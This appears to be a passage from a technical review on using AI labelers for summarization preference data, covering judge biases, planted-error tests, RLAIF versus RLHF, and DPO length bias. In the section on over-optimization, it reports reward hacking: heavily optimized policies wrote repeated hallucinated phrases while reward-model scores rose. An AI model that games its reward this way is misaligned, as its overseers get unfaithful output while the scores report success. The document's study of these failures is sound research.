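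Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that both wrote and judged summaries in their study. It picked its own summaries at rates within 1.5 points of the rates at which the other three judges picked them, while judges ordinarily differed by up to 15 points. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that, compared with other judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

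Self-preference also matters less when one model wrote both summaries in a pair, as Saito and colleagues point out. It could still affect the labels when a developer mixes summaries from several models, including the labeler.

### Which errors reach the training data?

Suppose a labeler prefers the smooth landlord summary with probability 0.7 when it judges the text, but on half of the pairs it simply picks a position. If the developer shows each pair once, in a random order, the smooth summary wins with probability

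$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The position errors shrink the reward gap from 0.85 to about 0.41 but do not change which summary the reward favors. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves a related result for reinforcement learning from comparisons. Position bias that is unrelated to the outcome adds noise to the training updates but does not change their average, provided that the order does not depend on what the policy wrote. If a developer always puts the new model's summary second, that condition fails and the bias consistently helps or hurts that model.

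Length bias instead shifts the labels in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human raters, argues that reward models tend to learn systematic shifts like this, whereas random errors do less harm. If a labeler chose the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 57 percent of the time, the best-fitting reward gap would be $\ln(0.57/0.43)$, or about 0.28. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer summary by about 17. The actual effect on how long a trained model's summaries are depends on the whole training run.

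Developers can also discard every pair on which the labeler changes its choice when the summaries swap places. This removes many position errors but can make a preference for style more prominent. In Fang and colleagues' data, labelers chose consistently more often when the two summaries shared little wording, and the preference for model-written text was also strongest in those pairs. Keeping only consistent choices would therefore increase the share of such pairs in the training set.

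Matching summary lengths before labeling reduces length bias more directly, but a model told to lengthen a summary may invent details. The developer would therefore need to check faithfulness both before and after matching the lengths.

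## When smooth writing and faithfulness conflict, which do AI labelers choose?

The hardest case for a labeler is a pair in which one summary is faithful but plain or short, and the other is smooth or long but wrong. In tests from 2026, researchers planted errors in answers to questions. The strongest judges usually chose the correct answer, but some weaker judges often chose the wrong one, especially after researchers had lengthened it. The large recent studies of summaries did not plant errors, so they are less direct evidence about this conflict.

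### What detection and length preference predict together

Here is an illustration with partly assumed numbers. In every pair, the wrong summary is also the longer one. The labeler catches 60 percent of the errors and rejects the wrong summary whenever it catches one. Otherwise it picks the longer summary 74 percent of the time, the rate at which longer first drafts won in Zarei and colleagues' study. It then chooses the faithful summary with probability

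$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.26 = 0.704$$

or in about 70 percent of such pairs. A labeler with a strong preference for length can therefore still favor faithfulness overall. With the same preference for length, the balance tips toward the wrong summary only if the labeler catches fewer than about 32 percent of the errors.

The labeler may also catch an error but give it little weight. If it acts on only half of the errors it catches, the probability that it picks the faithful summary falls to $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.26 = 0.48$, so it picks the wrong summary slightly more often.

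### Planted errors in plain, polished and padded answers

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the one we need, but it used answers to questions, with no source document. The questions covered medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer to include one of four errors: an invented claim, a reversed logical relationship, a qualified statement made absolute, or a missing condition. This produced 2,092 pairs. The team also made a polished variant of each pair, with a more formal and authoritative tone, and a padded variant that roughly doubled the length of the wrong answer only.

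Seven judges then chose the better answer overall, which the prompt described as "more accurate, complete, and reliable". When the correct answer came first, all seven chose it on 88 percent of the plain pairs. The table covers the other 245 pairs, on which at least one judge failed. It gives the percentage of these on which each judge chose correctly in both the plain and altered variants.

| Judge | Plain and polished | Plain and padded |
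|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9 | 10.6 |

Padding the wrong answer hardly affected the Claude models, but Llama scored less than half as high with padding as with polish. The two GPT-4o models did badly in both columns, partly because they often failed on the plain variant too. All these figures make the judges look worse than they would on ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked these 245 pairs for their difficulty.

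A second set of 139 pairs does not depend on the judges' earlier mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to its incorrect counterpart. The smooth landlord summary similarly mixes invented repairs with true facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer 76 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 51 percent. When the planted error was an invented claim, Sonnet's accuracy was 81 percent, but GPT-4o chose the answer with the invention in 58 percent of its choices and GPT-4o-mini in 73 percent.

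The judges did worse on missing conditions. Five of the seven, including Sonnet, chose the answer without the condition more than 60 percent of the time. There were only 30 such pairs, so these rates are uncertain. But the result makes sense, because a rule stated without its exception reads more smoothly and contains no false detail for a judge to detect. In a summary, omitting a condition could make a faithful statement unfaithful.

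Newer models do better on at least one small test. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus chose correctly on 96 to 98 percent of 80 hand-written pairs designed to expose known judge biases, while Claude Haiku did so on 76 percent. These pairs were not specific to summaries either.

### Does having the source help?

A summary labeler has an advantage over the judges in Li and colleagues' test because it can compare both texts with the source. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In that study, researchers planted errors in the work of AI agents that handle patient records. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct cases and could not tell correct work from work with errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them what the record system had returned greatly improved their detection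 of misreported values, but adding the agent's reasoning made it worse. The study measured detection, so it does not show which of two texts the judges would have preferred.

The fluency of an answer's reasoning may itself persuade judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), researchers interrupted the reasoning behind answers to questions with factual statements, and almost all the judges accepted fewer answers. The researchers conclude that smooth reasoning had misled the judges into accepting wrong answers, but the lower acceptance rate could also mean that the judges rejected more correct ones.

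AI labelers can choose poorly even when they have the source document. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested models on pairs of responses that come with a context document, including pairs of summaries that differ in faithfulness. Most open-weight models and specialist reward models scored only slightly above chance across the whole test. Many of them favored the shorter response, the opposite of the length bias that other studies found. The scoring method may have contributed to this for the open-weight models, because it used the probability that a model assigns to the text, and longer texts usually have a lower total probability. Labelers like these could choose a faithful summary only because it is shorter.

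### One overall verdict or a question about accuracy?

An older experiment shows how much the question matters. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them where necessary. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual errors. Four imitated English learners, two with spelling mistakes and two with grammatical mistakes. Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the versions, again without a source document.

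The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the outcome of a game. Version A's expected share of wins against version B, counting ties as half, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. The table applies this formula to the published ratings. Each figure is the expected share of wins, in percent, for a 100-word answer with about three factual errors.

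| Judge and question | Minor errors, against a short correct answer | Major errors, against a short correct answer | Major errors, against an ungrammatical correct answer of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, overall | 59 | 58 | 51 |
| Experts, overall | 49 | 31 | 22 |
| GPT-4, overall | 65 | 21 | 63 |
| Claude-1, overall | 68 | 40 | 61 |
| GPT-4, accuracy only | 28 | 11 | 22 |

When GPT-4 judged overall quality, it often favored a long answer with minor errors over a short correct one, and an answer with major errors over a correct one in bad grammar. When it judged only accuracy, in a separate query, both preferences reversed, so it could detect many of these errors. Wu and Aji also read its explanations and found cases in which GPT-4 identified the errors but still preferred the long answer with major errors to the short correct one.

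The overall prompt asked for a detailed and accurate answer, so some of the preference for length followed the instructions. These models are also long out of date.

Merely listing the criteria may not help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries. They padded one summary with redundant text and measured how many verdicts moved toward it. In a separate test, they gave one summary a more confident tone without changing its facts.

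| Judging method | Shift toward padding (points) | Shift toward confident tone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 | 4–11 |
| Verdict after considering accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 9–14 | 8–14 |
| Notes with quotations first, then scores from those notes | 0–2 | 0–2 |

These small judges were more susceptible to both changes when they considered the four criteria. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone led the judges to give the summary too much credit on criteria such as fluency. The third method nearly removed the shifts, but judges using it also called 82 to 94 percent of pairs ties when they compared two similar summaries without added cues. A developer who used it would get few preference labels from such pairs. The study gives no confidence intervals for these results.

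### Recent judges rated human summaries as more faithful

Stronger models can score faithfulness and fluency differently even when they rate both in one prompt. Liu and colleagues compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and European Union laws. For every source, people and models rated six anonymous summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked them overall. People rated 1,820 sets of summaries, and models rated 11,499.

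Human raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but they scored the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The next table shows how the AI judges scored the human summaries relative to each model's, excluding any model's scores for its own summaries. A positive number means the human summaries scored higher.

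| Compared with | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.38 | +0.49 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.42 | +0.41 | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.5 | +0.31 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.47 | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

The judges scored Claude's summaries above the human ones on coherence but almost half a point below them on faithfulness. If fluency had determined every score, Claude's summaries should have come out ahead on both. The split is good evidence that recent models can separate these qualities when a prompt defines each one and asks for separate scores.

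The human summaries also won the overall rankings. They ranked above each model's summaries in 66 to 90 percent of cases when people judged and in 70 to 95 percent when models judged. They were shorter on average than the models' summaries, so a preference for longer summaries did not decide the outcome.

These rankings still don't show what a labeler does when a developer asks only which of two summaries is better. The judges had just scored each summary for faithfulness, and the prompt told them not to judge by surface style. The human summaries were also more informative, so a judge that ignored faithfulness could still have ranked them first. A clearer test would use pairs in which the less faithful summary is the more informative one, and ask some judges for a single verdict and others for separate scores.

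Raters in this study could also count a summary as faithful when it added well-known facts from reliable outside references. Liu and colleagues checked the summaries with four automatic methods that split them into claims and look for support in the source and on the web. Human summaries scored higher on all four, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. All four methods used GPT-5.4 as the checker, so its mistakes could affect every score. With only the source as evidence, human summaries still led by about 0.06 on four of the five datasets. They trailed by 0.05 on news stories about research papers, where human writers often add background.

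The researchers also asked the five models to write abstracts of the study itself and found eight errors in them. Claude's abstract gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven, and GPT-5.4's named the wrong model as closest to the human summaries. Such errors don't make a text less fluent, so a labeler has to check the source to find them.

### Copied sentences lost almost every time

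Tapwal and colleagues also compared model-written summaries with extractive ones, which four older programs made by copying sentences from the source. The same five small judges chose the model-written summary as better overall in 19,965 of 20,000 comparisons.

Copying sentences from the source almost guarantees that an extract is faithful, though a copied sentence can mislead without its context. Faithfulness was clearly not enough to win. An extract of the landlord post might read, "He wants to bring buyers through this weekend and I don't know if I have to let them in." Every word comes from the post, but a judge can reasonably reject this extract because the reader cannot tell who "he" is, and the sale and the lease are missing.

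The result does not show that judges prefer hallucination, because the researchers did not report which model summaries contained hallucinations. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to better coverage and fluency. Their prompt asked for a faithful 500-word summary, and the documents were only 500 to 1,200 tokens long, so the model could keep most of the content.

Labels naming each summary's source may also explain some of the near-unanimity, if the judges saw them beside the extracts. When the same model wrote both summaries but one was labeled as a language model's and the other as an older method's, three of the five judges chose the one labeled as the language model's in all 1,000 comparisons.

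If the model's summary contained a hallucination in just 1 percent of the comparisons, or 200 of them, the judges must have chosen the hallucinated summary in at least 165 of those, because the extracts won only 35 times in total. Hallucinations would then seldom have made the model lose. Checking this would require annotating the summaries for hallucinations and looking at which summary the judges chose in those cases.

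### Why did one set of judges favor human writing and another reject it?

The judges in Liu and colleagues' study usually ranked human summaries first, while those in Fang and colleagues' study rarely chose them, even when the summaries were matched for length. The studies differed in several ways, so the two results don't contradict each other.

| | Liu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
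| Judges | Five leading models of early 2026 | Nine fairly small models |
| Task | Score four defined qualities, then rank six summaries | Name the better of two summaries |
| Human summaries | Mostly long or specialized sources, including novels and laws | News and how-to articles, 95 to 105 words |
| Human ratings of the same summaries | Yes | No |

Fang and colleagues gave their judges no criteria and told them to output only the name of the best summary. Their prompt is closer to a basic labeling prompt than the long rubric is. But the small judges might have rejected the human summaries even with a rubric, and the large ones might have preferred them without one. The human summaries also differed in quality and purpose. Giving both groups of judges the same summaries, once with the rubric and once without, would show how much the prompt and the model each contribute.

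Neither study isolates cases where faithfulness and smooth writing conflict. A preference for human-written summaries counts as a preference for faithfulness only when the human summary is the more faithful one. Fang and colleagues did not measure which summaries were more faithful, so their judges may often have been choosing between two faithful ones.

### Do people choose the faithful text more often?

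Whether people choose smooth writing or faithfulness depends on who they are. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers favored long answers with major errors over short correct ones, by about 58 to 42 percent. Even when asked to judge accuracy separately, they favored the long answer with minor errors over the short correct one, with an expected share of 60 percent. GPT-4's share on the same question was 28 percent.

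Experts were much harder to mislead. In their ratings, the long answer with major errors had an expected share of only 31 percent against the short correct answer and 22 percent against the ungrammatical one. They rated a long answer with minor errors and a short correct one almost equally. But experts were not consistently better than GPT-4, which was stricter about major errors when the alternative was the short correct answer. The expert ratings are less certain because they rest on 200 comparisons instead of 5,280.

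On a Polish legal exam, human specialists noticed serious faults that an automated examiner tended to penalize too lightly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a Claude 4 Sonnet answer of more than 3,500 words that contradicted itself and cited nonexistent legal provisions. A human assessor said "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The automated examiner gave too much credit for style and length, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to passing. The task was to write legal decisions, which requires more specialized knowledge than checking most summaries.

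Liu and colleagues also screened their raters. Candidates had to rate 20 sets of summaries, and only the 167 of 787 whose scores tracked an expert's on all four qualities could take part. The raters' preference for the more faithful human summaries therefore shows what screened raters choose with a detailed rubric. Unscreened crowd workers could reward errors that these raters, or a good AI labeler, would reject.

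## Did training on AI preferences produce fewer hallucinations than training on human preferences?

The best-known direct comparison found no significant difference in accuracy between summaries from a policy trained on AI preferences and those from one trained on human preferences. Raters compared summaries of 70 posts without knowing which policy wrote them. The researchers did notice some invented details that appeared only in the human-trained policy's summaries, and a later survey repeats that observation.

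### What human feedback did to accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues provide the baseline for human feedback. Their labelers compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. The labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61 percent of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43 percent of the time.

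Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their instructions capped the accuracy rating at 5 for any summary containing a statement the post did not support, however minor. The human-feedback policies beat the supervised ones on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage. This is good evidence that accuracy improved, but an average rating doesn't show how many summaries contained hallucinations. An average accuracy of 6 could mean that every summary scored 6 and none contained an unsupported statement, or that half scored 7 and the other half scored 5 and could each contain one.

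The labelers did not always choose the more accurate summary. Their instructions for comparing summaries generally gave more weight to clarity and capturing the essence of the post than to accuracy. In one pair, the poster was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other was accurate but left out most of her worries. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this pair from ten disputed ones to illustrate the trade-off, so it does not show how often labelers chose the less accurate summary.

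Human feedback looks worse on an automatic metric. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, tested versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the same kind of posts. Two versions had trained on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons. The table gives their scores on AlignScore, an entailment metric, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with beam search, which keeps several partial summaries as candidates.

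| Training | Beam search | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 89.2 | 83.5 |
| Supervised, with further training | 87.3 | 82.3 |
| DPO on human preferences | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | 83.1 | 75.9 |

DPO lowered AlignScore by about one point, no more than further supervised training did, while reinforcement learning lowered it by six to eight. With beam search, the supervised model responded to only 81 percent of posts, which might have inflated its score, but with greedy decoding it responded to 99 percent and the gap was wider. Still, AlignScore was a weak detector in Tamber and colleagues' tests, and GPT-J is a different model from those the labelers rated, so these scores do not overturn the human accuracy ratings.

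Evidence from outside this dataset is also mixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people favor assertive text and give too little weight to factuality in their overall preference scores. But in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), a study of question answering, annotators found far fewer factual errors after ordinary RLHF than after supervised training alone, though more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.

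Too much optimization clearly makes summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. Summaries improved at first. Then labelers liked them less even as their predicted quality rose, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the most heavily optimized policies wrote misspelled rants. It used the same phrase, "despite tried reasonable compromise offer", to summarize posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a work computer. The posters' own summaries mention no such offers, and all three posters are unlikely to have made one, so reward hacking probably produced a repeated hallucination as well as bad prose.

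### Equal win rates

Lee and colleagues first released their comparison in 2023, using PaLM 2 models that are now several generations old. Their best AI labeler agreed with human labelers on 78.0 percent of pairs, which they compare with 73 to 77 percent agreement among people. But they tested the labeler only on pairs where the human was confident, while the human figures probably include pairs that were harder to judge.

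They then trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and asked people to rank the policies' summaries by quality. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first policy in each pair won, before and after correcting for length. "Same-size" means the AI labeler was as small as the policy. In direct RLAIF, that small labeler scored each summary during training.

| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
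|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against supervised | 71 | 59 |
| RLHF against supervised | 73 | 61 |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50 | 47 |
| Same-size RLAIF against supervised | 68 | 59 |
| Direct RLAIF against supervised | 74 | 65 |
| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60 | 56 |

The difference between 71 and 73 percent was not significant, and the two policies tied when raters compared them directly. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

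The labels did not have to be very accurate to train a policy that beat the supervised model. The smallest labeler matched human preferences on only 62.7 percent of pairs, and on 56 percent of pairs it chose the summary in the same position after the two were swapped. The policy trained on its labels still beat the supervised model 68 percent of the time. Averaging the results from both orders probably reduced the effect of many of these position errors.

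A win rate measures how raters ranked overall quality, not how often either policy hallucinated. A policy could therefore win by covering more of the post even if it also invented more details.

### The observation about hallucination

Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both policies and found cases where the RLHF policy invented something and the RLAIF policy did not. One post was by someone with anxiety whose parents would not let them use the family's medical insurance to check for a heart problem. The RLHF summary added that the poster was 20 years old, which the post neither stated nor implied. In another case, people often described the poster as "boring" according to the RLHF summary, but as "good" according to the RLAIF summary.

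The researchers also found that the RLAIF policy's summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. Under the same heading, they mention that several RLAIF summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", which is also an extrinsic hallucination because the question was not in the post, even implicitly.

A third example in the paper shows how hard it is to judge faithfulness from selected cases. The poster had bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, and their mother was angry. The RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr, which is wrong unless the monitor counts as part of the computer. The RLHF summary gets both prices right but says that purchases over 2,000 kr need the mother's permission, when the post says only that the poster must tell her. By selecting cases like the price and the stock question, a reader could argue that the RLAIF policy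 was less faithful.

Reward models trained on human preferences can also favor invented questions. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of embarrassing stories, which do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model preferred the altered summary about 66 percent of the time, and the larger one about 25 percent of the time. Many Reddit posts end with a question, so a small reward model may learn to reward the question whether or not the poster asked it.

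To test their impressions, Lee and colleagues had annotators rank the two policies' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written which. The scores did not differ significantly. The researchers say a more systematic study is needed to establish whether the patterns hold at scale.

Seventy posts are too few to rule out a large difference. Suppose the RLHF policy hallucinated in 20 percent of its summaries and the RLAIF policy in 10 percent, independently of each other. We would expect about 13 posts where only the RLHF policy hallucinated and 6 where only the RLAIF policy did. If the policies were equally likely to hallucinate, a split at least that uneven among 19 posts would occur about one time in six. Researchers would need about 200 posts for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and about 900 if the rates were 20 and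 15 percent.

The annotators also ranked the summaries by accuracy instead of marking unsupported statements. A ranking shows which of two summaries seemed more accurate, but both could be faithful or both could contain inventions. The test therefore did not measure either policy's hallucination rate, and its null result does not show that the rates were equal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) repeats the observation that the RLHF policy sometimes hallucinated when the RLAIF policy did not. This accurately describes what the researchers saw, but readers could easily mistake it for a measured difference.

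### How much of the advantage was length?

Both kinds of preference training made summaries longer. The supervised summaries that Lee and colleagues sent to raters averaged 132 characters, the RLHF summaries 161 (22 percent longer) and the RLAIF summaries 164 (24 percent longer). AI labels lengthened summaries only slightly more than human labels did, even though language models often prefer longer text.

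To estimate the effect of length on the win rates, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each pair of policies:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two policies' summaries of the same post, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the raters' choices. If $b$ is positive, policy A wins more often when its summary is longer relative to B's. The corrected win rate is the model's prediction, $\sigma(a+b)$, when the lengths are equal.

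Correcting for length lowered RLAIF's win rate over the supervised model from 71 to 59 percent and RLHF's from 73 to 61, removing more than half of each policy's lead over 50 percent. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar method and found a smaller effect, with length explaining about a third of the gap between their larger human-feedback policy and the supervised model of the same size.

As in Zarei and colleagues' study, the extra words could be useful coverage, invented details or padding, and neither correction distinguishes between these. The corrected rates therefore don't show which policy is more faithful.

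The regression also assumes a particular relationship between length and preference, a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They use a plain ratio of lengths, which adds a distortion. A summary twice as long as its rival has a ratio of 2, 1 above equality, but one half as long has a ratio of 0.5, only 0.5 below it. Stiennon and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio, which treats the two cases as equal and opposite. This distortion may partly explain why RLAIF fell from 50 to 47 percent against RLHF when the average lengths were almost the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that training the policies to write summaries of similar length would be sounder.

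### Why the more accurate reward model did not win

The reward model trained on human labels picked the summary that people preferred in 79.3 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2 percent for the one trained on AI labels, yet the policies trained with the two models tied. One likely reason, according to Lee and colleagues, is that the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. This gave the human-feedback model an advantage on the test that it might not have with the raters who later judged the policies.

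That does not explain a second result, in which both reward models learned from AI labels, one set produced with a short prompt and the other with a detailed prompt and written reasoning. The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels was more accurate, at 77.9 percent against 74.2 percent. But people preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after correcting for length.

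Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a possible explanation. Accuracy depends only on which summary gets the higher score, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this with reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two summaries that the policy writes independently for post $x$. They prove that when the variance is low, the reward rises slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Their lower bound on training time grows as the variance to the power of −1/3. Suppose a policy writes the plain and smooth landlord summaries equally often. If one reward model separates them by 1 point and another by 0.01, the second has 10,000 times less variance, and the lower bound is about 22 times higher.

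The detailed prompt may have increased the variance of the rewards, because written reasoning made labels more decisive in *Constitutional AI*, and decisive labels train a reward model to put wider gaps between its scores. This is only a guess, since Lee and colleagues did not report that variance. Razin and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy can mislead when the test summaries differ from those the policy writes. The held-out test pairs came from OpenAI's earlier project, but during training the reward models scored summaries written by PaLM 2.

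A reward model could prefer the more faithful of two otherwise equal summaries every time and still do little to reduce hallucination, if it gives faithfulness a small reward and coverage a large one. Measuring how often the model agrees with human choices would not reveal this.

### Length bias in reward models and DPO

Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits and found that their reward models were biased toward longer summaries. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89 percent of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63 or 66 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). The model was still good at detecting some factual errors. When the researchers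 reversed the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time.

DPO can exaggerate length even more. In the Reddit data, the chosen summaries average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that policies trained with ordinary DPO wrote responses about twice as long on average, far outside the range of lengths in the training data. A lower $\beta$ made them longer still. The preferences came from humans, so replacing an AI labeler with people would not have prevented the problem.

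Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) + \alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a summary and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen summary is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less left to learn from the pair. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ and a smooth landlord summary that is 20 tokens longer than the plain one. If the labeler chose the smooth summary, the pair's first update is about 54 percent as strong as in ordinary DPO. If it chose the plain one, the update is about 46 percent stronger.

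With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected policies won up to 15 percent more often on Reddit summaries at matched average lengths. Park and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. The correction would weaken the reward for the invented repairs, but it would weaken the reward for a true detail of the same length just as much.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model scored a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct one. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the concise correct answer over the wrong one about as often as chance would predict, but did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalized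 padding so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one.

A summarizer trained against such a model might leave out facts instead of inventing them, though the study did not test summaries. Fein and colleagues also found that all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer expressed with doubt. They reduced both biases by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to length or doubt and removing it before the model computes its score.

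### Later studies rarely count hallucinations

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, still cites Lee and colleagues for the finding that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization. Several later studies use the same Reddit data, but they test other training methods and mostly measure overall preference. In the human evaluation for *MA-RLHF* (2024), annotators considered hallucination and wordiness only when two summaries were equally good overall.

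*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports win rates from GPT-4 and from the DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later found to favor padding. Its method also used that reward model to select which of the policy's responses needed improvement. The method raised one policy's win rate over the supervised baseline from 65.8 to 76.8 percent when judged by the reward model, and from 70.4 to 79.2 percent when judged by GPT-4. Neither result shows whether the summaries became more faithful.

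*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) comes closer to the measurement that Lee and colleagues lacked. Two clinicians independently marked hallucinations in discharge instructions for hospital patients without knowing which model had written each summary, and the team then resolved their disagreements. The models were trained with DPO on pairs of a draft and a revision with fewer hallucinations, so the study tests a method for reducing hallucinations and does not compare ordinary AI and human preferences. The same counting procedure would work for that comparison, using two policies that start from the same model and differ only in whether AI or humans labeled their training pairs.

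## Which kinds of AI feedback raise or lower hallucination?

AI feedback can make a summarizer hallucinate more or less, depending on which model labels the summaries, what it checks, and the training method. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on four kinds of AI feedback. Overall scores from a small labeler made its summaries less faithful, while sentence-by-sentence checks by a larger labeler made them much more faithful. The same sentence checks lowered faithfulness when the researchers replaced DPO with other training methods.

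### Four ways to score a summary

The researchers took 2,000 documents from each of seven datasets, which cover news, how-to guides, government reports, medical papers, everyday dialogues, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarized the documents. Three were older systems trained on news summaries (BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5). Seven were open-weight language models, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, and three were proprietary, such as GPT-4 Turbo. The resulting dataset, FeedSum, has about 125,000 summaries, each scored in four ways:

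| Feedback | Labeler | Output | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model score | Llama 3 8B | One score from 1 to 5 | 0.36 |
| Large-model score | Llama 3 70B | One score from 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Separate scores | Llama 3 70B | Scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness | 0.59 |
| Sentence checks | Llama 3 70B | Percentages for the same three qualities | 0.65 |

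The last column shows how well each kind of feedback ranked individual summaries in a separate dataset with human ratings.

The prompt for a single score covers only the summary's quality, from "bad" to "perfect", and does not mention accuracy. The prompt for a separate faithfulness score includes an instruction to penalize hallucinated facts. The sentence checks use FineSurE, which labels errors in each sentence and checks for key facts.

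The sentence checks have an advantage because the faithfulness score needs only the source. The completeness and conciseness scores partly depend on human work, since a language model extracts the key facts from a summary written by a person.

### From scores to 92,000 pairs

In each pair, the chosen summary scored at least 4 out of 5, or at least 80 percent, and the rejected summary scored at least 1 point or 20 percentage points lower. When the labeler gave three scores, the researchers averaged them. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 92,000 pairs for each kind of feedback.

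Song and colleagues print one of these pairs, based on a radio report about a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president. The chosen summary, by GPT-4 Turbo, scored 100 percent for faithfulness, 60 for completeness and 100 for conciseness. The rejected one, by Mistral 7B, scored 25, 60 and 50. The rejected summary says attackers had struck the US embassy in Islamabad, but the transcript mentions only "the attack" without saying where it happened.

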